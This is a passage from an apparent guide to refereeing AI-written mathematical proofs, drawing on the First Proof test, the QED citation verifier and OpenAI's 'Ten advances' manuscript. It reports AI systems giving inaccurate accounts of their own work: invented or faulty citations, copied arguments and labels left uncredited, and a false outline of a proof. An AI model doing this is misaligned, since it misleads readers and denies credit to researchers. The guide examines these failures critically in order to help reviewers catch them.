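| Another source proves it | Replace the reference | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Problem 2 | Minor revisions |
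| It is probably true, but no known source proves it | Ask for a full proof and have an expert review it | ProofCouncil, Problem 8 | Reject |
| It is an open problem, or as hard as the paper's own theorem | Treat the theorem as unproved | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Problems 3 and 4 | Reject |
| It is false | Look for a different argument | UCLA harness, Problem 3 | Reject |

The second row is the hardest to judge. At the crucial point in its answer to Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited one source that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the general statement was probably true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and found some ideas, but concluded that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions. Either way, if this were a paper under review, the author would have to supply the missing proof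 and someone would have to check it.

When the second step fails, it makes sense to test the statement on small or extreme cases before searching for another source, because a counterexample would make the search unnecessary.

### An automated citation check

QED, an open-source harness for writing proofs, automates much of this procedure. In *QED* (2026), An, Ye and colleagues write that they added a citation verifier because "a high percentage" of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced in research-level proofs were faulty, though they give no exact figure. The faults included invented theorem statements, wrong attributions, dead links and real sources that did not contain the claimed result.

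QED first makes the citations easier to check. The agent that writes the proof must give the exact statement of every cited theorem, its title, authors and location, and an explanation of why each of its conditions holds. A separate agent, which sees the problem and the finished proof but not the first agent's reasoning, then checks five things for each citation:

- The link to the source works.
- The title and authors match.
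- The exact statement is at the stated location.
- The quotation matches the source word for word.
- The proof applies the theorem correctly, with all its conditions satisfied.

These checks cover the first three steps of the procedure. The fourth check is stricter than normal mathematical practice, since authors often restate a theorem in their own notation. The strictness is useful here because a change from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" can be easy to miss in a paraphrase. QED checks the proof line by line only after the citations and the other structural checks have passed, so even a harmless error like the one about Sadowsky should send the proof back.

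An and colleagues also tested QED with parts of the system removed, on two probability problems it had already solved. Without the required format, the agent did not state the cited results precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem, which made the application invalid. In others the application was correct, but the explanation lacked the detail a human expert would need to verify it easily.

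Without the citation verifier, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Readers could not check the theorem, although it was not invented. This comparison shows what can go wrong without the two safeguards but not how often, because it covers only two problems, and An and colleagues do not report the share of faulty citations with the verifier on.

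The only rate they report is for QED's whole verification process. Using GPT-5.5, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts later accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure citation accuracy, since the experts were judging whether each proof was correct. The sample is also small. Even if one in seven accepted proofs were wrong, there would be about a 7% chance that all 17 were correct, assuming the proofs were independent.

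Automated checks have also failed in practice, as with Submission 3B, which came from a harness that had tried to check its citations. For any cited theorem that a large part of the proof depends on, a person who knows the field should still open the source and compare it with what the paper claims.

Referees can speed up that work by asking authors for the information QED requires: the exact statement, its location, and a reason why each condition holds. An author could have corrected the Sadowsky reference while providing it. There would have been no location to give for the false lemma in submission 3B.

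## Finding the earlier work that a paper leaves out

A missing reference is harder to detect than a bad one because the reader has to look for works that the paper does not name. Unlike checking a reference list, this search has no natural end, since a reader who finds nothing may have used the wrong search terms. Checking the mathematics line by line will not reveal the omission either.

Deciding what deserves credit also takes judgement. Papers don't normally cite a source for the quadratic formula, and crediting every routine technique would make them hard to read. A step needs a citation when specialists would recognize it as a particular person's idea, or when an earlier paper used it on the same problem. Specialists can disagree about whether a step meets either condition.

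The people most likely to notice an omission are those whose work is missing. In June 2026, one of First Proof's referees complained that an answer omitted the referee's own paper. In August, Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, noticed that OpenAI had left out one of his papers. Most manuscripts will not happen to reach someone whose work they omit, so readers need a way to search for missing work.

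### Four ways to search

A good way to start is to describe the proof's key step in the field's standard terms, as a tool applied to an object, and search for the two together. For example, OpenAI's sphere-packing proof of 1 August applies the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned his own 2016 paper with Henry Cohn as the first result. An hour later, the first result was OpenAI's posting. It therefore helps to limit searches made after a release to earlier dates.

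A step may also be well known under another description, as in First Proof's Problem 3, about weighted coins. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the central tool in ProofCouncil's answer was, after a trivial rescaling, an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. One case of this conjecture says that if eight numbers add up to zero or more, so do at least seven of the 28 possible pairs. ProofCouncil did not make the connection, so it missed a theorem by Pokrovskiy that would have extended its answer to every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶. To guard against this, a reader can restate the key step without the application, here as a fact about sums of numbers instead of coins, and search for that too.

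Coined terms and unusual notation are also useful clues. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof's Problem 2, he changed the question to one about surfaces made of flat triangles, so that no system could apply the published theorem directly. A system would have to find its own proof, or recognize that Schwartz's paper was relevant and translate the argument. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

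Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's answer followed his 2025 paper line by line in places and used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness's answer used the same four labels. Its bibliography included older works on Möbius bands by Sadowsky and Wunderlich but not Schwartz's paper, an omission one referee called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half followed him closely. Checking the bibliography for his name would not have revealed this fault.

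Search engines handle single letters badly, so a reader should search for a coined term such as "T-pattern" together with the subject, and compare the labels in any paper that turns up. Original work in one part of a proof does not rule out copying in another. The second half of ProofCouncil's answer contained a construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees.

The next step is to search for the problem's keywords. First Proof's Problem 1 concerns the automorphisms, or symmetries, of mathematical structures that a computer can describe. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave similar, correct answers. The referees found that both used arguments close to a technique of Turetsky's without mentioning him or anyone else who had used it. They named three papers that the answers should have cited, including Turetsky's "Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably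 Categorical Structure", whose title shares several keywords with the problem.

A keyword search finds candidate papers, but the reader still has to compare the arguments. ProofCouncil solved the same problem in much the same way as the contributors, and the referees listed no references missing from its solution. The contributors took several days to find their example. One referee thought an expert who knew Turetsky's work well could have solved the problem in a few hours, which suggests how useful the uncredited technique was.

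The last step is to ask specialists, starting with people who wrote the closest papers found so far. Sending them the key step of the proof and asking where they have seen it before is better than sending the whole manuscript and asking whether it is new. The narrower question takes less time to answer, and a specialist may recognize an idea that has no standard name to search for.

When a search finds earlier work, the remedy depends on what the two papers share. If they use the same known fact, the manuscript may only need to cite a good source. If they use the same method, the author should name its originator where the manuscript uses it. If they share wording or notation, they need a more thorough comparison, because other passages may have come from the same source.

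### The "Ten advances" manuscript and its press release

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. It published several documents with the announcement, and they differ in how they treat earlier work. The manuscript, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, is nearly 250 pages long and has the same title as the press release. *How the Ideas Came Together* describes how each proof emerged. A model wrote it after reading the finished papers and the original chains of thought, the text the system produced while working. OpenAI also released Lean proofs of the results.

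The first result is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Gorbachev in 2000, and Cohn and Elkies in 2003, showed that certain functions give upper limits on the density. If the centres of the balls are at least 1 apart, the function must be zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves, must never be negative. OpenAI's chapter shows how the best limit of this kind behaves as the number of dimensions grows. This is the first improvement since 1978 in the exponential rate at which the known upper limit shrinks.

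Both halves of the proof use the Mellin transform. For a function f that depends only on the distance x from the origin, the transform is

M_f(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(x) x^(s−1) dx.

If f̂ is the Fourier transform of f in n dimensions, then

M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2−s) · Γ(s/2) / Γ((n−s)/2) · M_f(n−s),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Replacing f by its Fourier transform therefore amounts to replacing s by n − s and multiplying by a known factor. The function e^(−πx²) provides a quick check. It is its own Fourier transform, and both sides of the identity equal ½π^(−s/2)Γ(s/2).

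Cohn and Miller (2016) give this identity in Section 5 of *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* and apply it to the functions that Cohn and Elkies had studied. The manuscript contains the same formula, with different letters, for the same kind of function. The 1 August copy does not cite the 2016 paper. Cohn is an author of eight of the 24 entries in the chapter's reference list, including two with Miller.

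The proof does overlap with earlier work, but less than some accounts suggest. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* says the proof hinges on an argument that first appeared in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. But the manuscript doesn't present the identity as new. It calls the underlying calculation standard and cites a 1971 textbook and an online handbook of formulas. Cohn and Miller don't claim credit for the identity either. They say it follows from "a short calculation" and refer readers to a textbook by Lieb and Loss.

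The two papers also use the identity for different purposes. Cohn and Miller had computed numbers that appeared to be simple fractions, such as −27/10 in dimension 8, and they used the identity to restate this pattern in terms of Mellin transforms. OpenAI's proof treats s as a complex number and bounds the Mellin transform on both edges of a strip of such numbers. These bounds force the transform to be tiny along a line inside the strip, which limits how much of a function can lie near the origin. The 2016 paper contains no argument of this kind. OpenAI probably needed to add only a sentence crediting Cohn and Miller with applying the Mellin identity to these functions.

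Miller himself objected mainly to the narrative, saying that its second page presents the Mellin transform as the first new idea. The narrative gives two references with the identity, but it introduces the transform just after describing a failed first approach, so the transform reads like a turning point. Miller was also "deeply impressed" by the sphere-packing result itself.

The dispute over the third result differs in that the manuscript did credit its main sources. The result concerns groups, which are systems of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of an object. A countable group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set can reproduce any finite part of its multiplication table almost perfectly. Mathematicians had wondered for about 25 years whether every countable group is sofic, and OpenAI's chapter constructs one that is not.

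The key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Scientific American lists the result among those that used recent ideas "without properly citing them". But the chapter's abstract in the 1 August manuscript states that the proof starts from Kun's decomposition and the Kun–Thom obstruction. Thom described the result on MathOverflow as "creative and at the same time elementary".

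The press release was much less careful. In its original wording, which the technology blogger Willison (2026) quoted on the day it came out, OpenAI claimed that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio, of the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that the papers of 2016 and 2019 show the field had not stalled.

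OpenAI's manuscript supports Fournier-Facio. Its section on related work describes papers from 2020 and 2024 that would yield a non-sofic group if certain unproved statements were true. It also describes papers from 2024 and 2025 that disproved the Aldous–Lyons conjecture, which is more general than the claim that every group is sofic. OpenAI could reply that none of these papers settled the main question, but few readers of the press release would have guessed that they existed. The claim was fairer to sphere packing, where the main exponential rate had not changed since 1978 and later work had improved only smaller factors.

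OpenAI soon withdrew the claim. The later version of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". *ThanksNOTgiving*, a flyingpenguin blog post that criticizes OpenAI, says the company made this change after Scientific American's article. But the article already mentions the change, so OpenAI must have made it earlier.

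Accounts also conflict over what the manuscript cites. On 3 August, Miller wrote that OpenAI had not cited the 2016 paper. According to the flyingpenguin post, from September or later, the manuscript lists the paper in its bibliography and cites it once, for a preliminary step. The 1 August copy shows that Miller was right about the original version. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI added the citation afterwards, and it had told Scientific American that it planned "small updates" that week. A dated copy of the revised manuscript would show whether it did. Critics of a manuscript's citations should save a copy of the version they read, because authors can change an online paper without a visible record.

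### The charge of misconduct

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was disregarding earlier researchers "in a deliberate way". He called the pattern "completely systematic" and said that it pointed to research misconduct. He was more tentative in his written statement, where he said that OpenAI's model might have been unable to find the right citations and that he hoped this was the explanation. He had stopped reading soon after reaching the second page of the narrative, so he expected more omissions but had not yet looked for them.

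Fournier-Facio thought that the OpenAI mathematicians who prepared the manuscript had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and blamed a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". He still wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The reply does not answer the complaint, which was about credit. The press release expresses respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, which makes authors responsible for both correctness and citations. But the release's own remarks on attribution concern whether a human or an AI system produced a proof. Miller had received no reply from OpenAI by 16 August.

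Under US federal rules, plagiarism counts as research misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. The public evidence does not show that OpenAI left out the 2016 paper on purpose. The missing citation is for an identity found in textbooks, and two chapters later the manuscript names its main sources in the abstract. Recklessness is easier to argue, because OpenAI had already received warnings. After one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, a mathematician said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the proof did not credit "very similar ideas in the literature". She added that the omission would have been "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those results. First Proof's report on the copied labels followed in June, and it included an OpenAI model working alone. By August, OpenAI had good reason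 to search for earlier uses of every key step.

### Old solutions announced as new

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a result that it found in someone else's paper. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but GPT-5 had found those solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil later deleted the post.

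GPT-5 had done something useful, since mathematicians can easily overlook a solution in an old or obscure paper, but the announcement was wrong. A reader should therefore search for the theorem itself before looking for the sources of individual steps. This search should include older names for the problem and more general results that would imply the theorem. If the problem appears on a list of open problems, that is a reason to run this search rather than skip it.

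In 2025, a model found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. If asked to look, a later model could probably have found a paper that was left out in 2026 even though it was the first result of a web search.

### Why earlier work goes missing

Miller suggests that OpenAI was careless about citations, or that its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the appropriate source. The model may also have worked out the step itself. More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model might rediscover an idea, and the people preparing the manuscript might then fail to search for earlier work.

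Independent rediscovery is very unlikely in the Schwartz case. Two correct proofs of the same formula must have many features in common, but their labels are a free choice. Suppose that an author working alone had a one-in-three chance of choosing each of Schwartz's four labels, which is generous even if some are natural abbreviations. The chance of matching all four would be 1 in 81. The shared terms and the passages that match line by line make independent rediscovery even less likely.

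Careless human preparation cannot explain the Schwartz case either, because the systems produced their answers without human help, but the instructions may have contributed. In its prompt, OpenAI asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements". A model can meet this requirement by proving every statement, even if it took the proofs from someone else. OpenAI also asked for the standards of scholarship found in the mathematical literature, which include crediting sources, but did not state explicitly that a borrowed argument needs a citation. Running the same problems with and without a more explicit request would be an easy way to test whether it helps.

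We also don't know whether the systems got Schwartz's paper from training or opened it while they worked. First Proof allowed limited downloading of papers during the test and has published the systems' logs. If a log shows that a system opened the paper, the source was available when the system wrote its answer, and a better harness could have kept track of it. If the paper came from training, the system may have had no record of the argument's source.

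The Turetsky case is less clear. The referees thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems knew of Turetsky's work, because its title shares keywords with the problem. This overlap is good evidence that a search would have found the paper, but weaker evidence that the systems had used it, because words such as "automorphism" and "structure" are common in this field. The referees made their criticism conditional on the systems having known of the work.

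Rediscovery is most plausible for the Mellin step. A system that had learned the identity from any of the textbooks could have applied it to Cohn–Elkies functions without the 2016 paper, and it would have arrived at the same formula. The textbooks could therefore explain the similarity, which Miller takes as evidence that OpenAI "surely" used the 2016 paper in training. ProofCouncil's use of a special case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture also looks like rediscovery. Recognizing the connection would have strengthened its answer, so there was no reason to leave it out.

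The tests in the table could help to separate the explanations in future cases.

| Test | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Compare labels, coined terms and wording with the earlier paper | A close match makes independent rediscovery unlikely. The absence of a match settles little, because a model can paraphrase. |
| Search the log of the run for the earlier paper | If the system opened the paper, the omission was avoidable. If it did not, memory and rediscovery both remain possible. |
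| Ask the same model, without web access, who has used the step before | If it names the paper, it could have traced the idea and nobody asked. If it cannot, it may have lost track of the source or never have learned it. |
| Give the problem to a similar model trained without the earlier paper | If this model finds the same step, rediscovery becomes much more plausible. |

For "Ten advances", only OpenAI can run most of these tests. The published narrative is poor evidence of where the ideas came from, because a model wrote it afterwards to explain the proofs readably. The original chains of thought would be more informative, although even they might not mention a source the system had learned from in training.

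The reason for an omission matters for deciding who is to blame and how to prevent the next one, but the author should cite the earlier work whatever the reason. Mathematicians who rediscover a published idea still cite the earlier paper once they learn of it, and an author who publishes a model's proof can do the same.

### Unpublished work

None of these searches can find unpublished ideas. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reported that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the result. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September. One participant in private conversations with OpenAI has alleged that they involved excluding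 a mathematician because he worked at Anthropic, as well as remarks that the participant took as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes this description, and the technology site TNW reported that no independent account had emerged. Dated drafts, messages and system logs could show who had which idea first and whether OpenAI's system had access to it, but outsiders cannot obtain most of these records. In a comment that Willison quoted, Terence Tao warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions. If they do stop, searches will miss more of the earlier work behind proofs.

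## Judging whether an expert can follow the argument

A paper can cite every source it should and still be nearly unreadable. Legibility is how readily an expert in the field can follow a proof and say why it works. It affects how hard every other check is, because a reader who cannot follow a step cannot tell whether it is right. In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the June test. For example, one referee thought the approach in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 was correct, but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the answer and fix its problems.

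### Five checks

Two readers are more likely to agree on narrower questions, such as the five below, than on whether a paper is "clear".

| Question | How to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the overview true? | After reading the proof, write one line on what each part does and compare the result with the overview | The overview describes a step that the proof does not take |
| Does the hardest step get the most space? | Before reading, write down where you expect the difficulty, then see how much space that step gets | A bare citation, or an appeal to "standard arguments" |
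| Does the notation earn its place? | List each new term and symbol, with its definition and how often the paper uses it | A term with no definition, or two symbols for one quantity |
| Are there figures where the field needs them? | Look at a few human papers on the same subject | You have to draw the picture yourself |
| Can you say why the proof works? | Put the paper away and explain the main idea to a colleague in a few sentences | You can confirm each step but cannot explain the idea |

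The questions about the hardest step and the main idea need a specialist, but any trained mathematician can make a good start on the other three.

### How the June answers did

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 was a correct proof that included, partway through, an outline of the rest of the argument. In the report by Abouzaid and colleagues, a referee calls this outline "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". No step of the proof depended on the outline, so the referee still rated the answer essentially flawless.

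A false overview can still cause a reader to miss a real error. Suppose the overview in the imaginary manuscript on Mantel's theorem describes removing the dots one at a time, but the proof removes them in pairs. Removing pairs requires two starting cases instead of one. A reader who trusts the overview will see the check for n = 2 and will not notice that n = 1 is missing.

A reader can find the hardest step more easily by thinking about the problem before opening the paper. First Proof's contributors wrote down in advance where they expected difficulty. For Problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed three steps: realizing that the answer is yes, constructing a certain map, and verifying that the map always takes values in the right set. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two and a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification. No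 system passed. Apart from the missing crucial step, the referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer "generally lucid and readable", so someone who skimmed it could easily have been impressed.

Too much detail also makes a proof hard to follow. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 1 was correct, but it was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought. It included proofs of statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. The harness's answer to Problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Lines like this are easy to check, but they don't show the reader which parts of the argument deserve attention.

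Poor notation can make it unclear whether a proof is correct. In its answer to Problem 7, the UCLA harness used the word "admissible" extensively without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and judged the proof correct on that reading. In its answer to Problem 9, the harness switched between "maj" and "m" for one quantity and between "des" and "d" for another. Even ProofCouncil's essentially flawless answer to Problem 5 left some notation undefined, and it proved its most important lemma without first explaining how much depended on it.

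None of the four answers to Problem 2 contained a figure, although the problem is about bending a strip of triangles into a twisted band. The referees said that mathematicians in this subject need figures to judge whether such constructions are correct. The four answers to Problem 7, in topology, had none either. First Proof required answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can draw diagrams. In its prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI asked for careful lemmas but did not mention figures, so that model might have drawn some if asked. The notation in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 impressed the referees, but only after they had disentangled it. A figure would probably have saved them some of that work.

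Problem 7 also shows the difference between confirming a proof and seeing why it works. The problem is to decide whether every space built in a certain way is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself. All four systems found a space that is not. ProofCouncil showed that its example has the shape of a sphere, which any topologist knows is not contractible. The other systems used homology, an algebraic way of detecting holes, which also settles the question but reveals less about what the space looks like. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's calculation is harder to verify because it doesn't specify which version of homology it uses, apart from a passing mention of "cellular" at the end.

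Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for Problem 6 that the referees still found hard to learn from. The problem concerns a tree (a network without loops) with a whole number attached to each node. Exactly one node has a number smaller than its number of neighbours. The task is to show that some node is "irreducible", meaning it cannot be split in a certain way. The contributors, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, could state their strategy in one sentence: either the exceptional node is irreducible, or the tree has an end node numbered 1, which must be irreducible. A referee of the UCLA harness's answer wrote that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". With a sentence like Greene and McCoy's near the start, readers would have known what each argument was for.

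### A well-written answer

Machine-written proofs can read well. The referees thought that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 1 had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human solution. That answer cost $13, while the UCLA harness, which runs on the same model, produced a similar but pedantic proof at a cost of $189.

On four of the five problems that both systems passed (1, 2, 7 and 9), the referees' remarks favour the writing of the model working alone. On the fifth, Problem 6, they criticized both. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that repeatedly checking for gaps leads a harness to add justifications, while nothing pushes it as strongly to remove any. Harnesses can also write well, and one referee thought that ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 7 came closest to the work of "an actual mathematician".

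The quality of the writing also varies within one system. In October, First Proof found that a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, but four of the system's ten answers received full marks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Readers should therefore judge each paper separately.

### Reading the October manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October let many more mathematicians read such proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses over the next few days. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than ten of the problems, wrote that a "cursory glance" suggested the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". Wilton expected checking and digesting all those proofs to take months.

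Aaronson gave a more detailed account in *Shtetl-Optimized*, about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is computationally hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. He quoted text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. On the night the manuscript was released, she called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

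Moshkovitz found many citations irrelevant and confusing. The manuscript cited earlier work without explaining why it could be used, even though known results seemed to rule this out. She also struggled to find out what the proof's "noise gadget" achieves. A gadget of this kind tests whether a string of symbols is a valid encoding of some information. Readers need to know that valid encodings usually pass (completeness) and that strings far from valid ones usually fail (soundness). Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for both claims, and it assembled them from statements scattered through the paper.

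These are faults of exposition, and an editor could fix them without changing the proof. Moshkovitz also called the encoding itself "alien craziness" and thought there might be a proof with a more natural encoding. That is a comment on the mathematics, since an unfamiliar construction can seem strange even when an author explains it well.

Her remark about impossibility results suggests another check for papers on famous problems. The author should say what blocked earlier attempts and where the new argument gets past it. Specialists will look for this first, because an argument that does not address a known obstacle is often wrong.

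theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a writer who thought most, perhaps all, of the papers were hard to read even for experts. But Roman Sauer, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, quickly recognized one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory. So at least some specialists could identify a central idea quickly, though it must have helped that Sauer had used this one before.

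All these reactions date from the first two weeks, and most readers had looked at only a few papers. The reactions are good evidence that some manuscripts had serious faults of exposition, but they aren't enough to determine how many did.

### Does a proof need readers?

Mathematicians disagree about how much these faults matter when a proof is correct. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that human understanding is the product of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are its "residue". Collas draws on the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding" and compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. On this view, a theorem is valuable because it helps to pass on a way of thinking, which each reader has to rebuild. Machines can now take on responsibility for correctness,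 which is the easier half of the work, but the harder half, which includes reading proofs, repairing them and relating them to other work, takes years.

Akshay Venkatesh and Ravi Vakil expressed similar views at a live recording for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). Venkatesh compared doing mathematics to storytelling and questioned whether proof is its central activity. Vakil added that some brilliant mathematicians had ideas that went nowhere because they could not convince others of them. Tao's test makes this view a rule for authors by treating a proof that no human can explain as incomplete.

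The opposing view is that a correct, checked theorem is immediately useful. For example, one of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page manuscript proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the theorem has a Lean proof, with a formal statement only nine lines long. Mathematicians can use the bound in their own work without reading the 199 pages.

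Others have already built on the result. Leech and colleagues mention a follow-up paper and four other manuscripts in the release that cite it. Those four are weak evidence that mathematicians find the theorem useful, because the same company released them on the same day. But the basic point is sound, since mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they have not read.

Using theorems in this way is risky when nobody has read or formally checked their proofs. Another October manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if a given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed when they wrote. An error in either would leave a gap in the proof. Formal checking can remove much of this risk, but it would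 not make any of the three papers easier to read.

Formal checking cannot help anyone reuse the method. The manuscript on the zeta function also introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes or similar numbers by filtering out the rest. Other mathematicians can apply the bound straight away, but they have to understand the sieve before adapting it to a different question.

The unit distance problem shows how valuable such understanding can be. Alex Kontorovich said at the Quanta event that, within a week of the AI solution, mathematicians had used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem. This supports Collas's view that a proof's ideas matter more than its verdict. It also shows that mathematicians can sometimes absorb a useful idea in days, although relating it to the rest of the field may well take years.

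A lack of understanding can also limit the theorem itself. ProofCouncil did not identify its main tool for the weighted coins as a case of a known conjecture. A reader who understood the proof and knew the literature could have extended the answer to many more probabilities.

These cases suggest that research with a correct theorem but an unreadable proof can fairly be called unfinished, though the theorem itself can't. Others can already rely on the theorem, but much of what the proof could teach them is still out of reach. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an extreme example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

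An author who releases an unclear paper saves some time, but every serious reader then has to reconstruct the argument separately. If fifty specialists each lose a day to scattered definitions, it would have been worth spending several weeks making the paper clearer.

### Explanations on request

One could reply that authors no longer need to explain their proofs, because readers can ask a model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that mathematicians who understood the October papers could do many new things with the ideas. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

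Models can already help readers. Astra gave Moshkovitz the two claims she was looking for. The writer quoted by theHigherGeometer reported that someone called Lance had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and received one. The writer asked why OpenAI had not done the same. The question is reasonable, because a single rewrite before release would have helped every reader.

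Neither case shows that model-written explanations are reliable. ProofCouncil's false outline in June was a model's explanation of a correct proof, and only an expert who had worked through the details could tell it was wrong. A Lean certificate would not help, because it covers only the formal proof, not a summary a model writes later. Moshkovitz was well placed to judge Astra's reply, but a newcomer to the field would have found this much harder.

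Readers can reduce the risk by asking several models. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find errors in any promising argument, then reads the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as conclusive. The same procedure would work for explanations. Readers can ask a second model to find a place where the explanation and the proof disagree, then check that place themselves.

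Models are also imperfect judges of clarity. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested six models on 218 pieces of formal mathematics submitted to Lean's library, Mathlib. Each piece had an initial version that reviewers sent back and a later version that they accepted. The models scored both versions on qualities such as structural clarity and use of the existing library. Depending on the model, the accepted version scored higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, which is well above chance. However, the test used code for a proof checker, which follows stricter conventions than ordinary mathematical writing, and it did not measure whether anyone understood the accepted proofs better.

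Research on software suggests a way to measure whether experts can follow a proof. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes doctoral work in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, part of which analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained software. A similar experiment could give specialists the same correct proof, with a model-written explanation for only half of them. All of them would then identify the hardest step and adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem. These tasks would reveal more than asking whether the explanation felt helpful. Some of the explanations should contain a deliberate error like the one in ProofCouncil's outline, to find out how often specialists notice.

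## Checking the mathematics by reading, by model review and by formal proof

A proof with a clear overview and sound references can still contain a false step. To check for one, a specialist can read the proof, an AI model can review it, or someone can translate it into Lean and run the proof checker.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | False steps, gaps, uncredited ideas, and the reason a proof works | Errors in long calculations, and anything the reader skips or misreads | Hours to weeks of a specialist's time |
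| Model review | Many local errors, with a reason for each | About a third of the known errors in one small test on research proofs | Someone's time to separate real errors from false alarms |
| Formal proof | Any step of the formal version that does not follow | Errors in the printed version, a formal statement that differs from the paper's, bad citations, poor exposition | Computing, and someone's time to compare the statements |

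### Reading: a supposed error in a lemma on quantum games

People who check proofs also make mistakes, as happened with Chapter 6 of the "Ten advances" manuscript. The chapter is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, who cannot talk to each other. The players win if their answers satisfy the game's rule. They may share entangled quantum particles, which can help them coordinate their answers better than any plan agreed in advance.

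In the repeated game, the referee asks the questions for all n rounds at once, and the players must win every round. If they cannot be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning all n should shrink exponentially as n grows. This is hard to prove because a player's answer in one round can depend on the questions in all the others. OpenAI's chapter proves the exponential decrease for every finite game of this kind.

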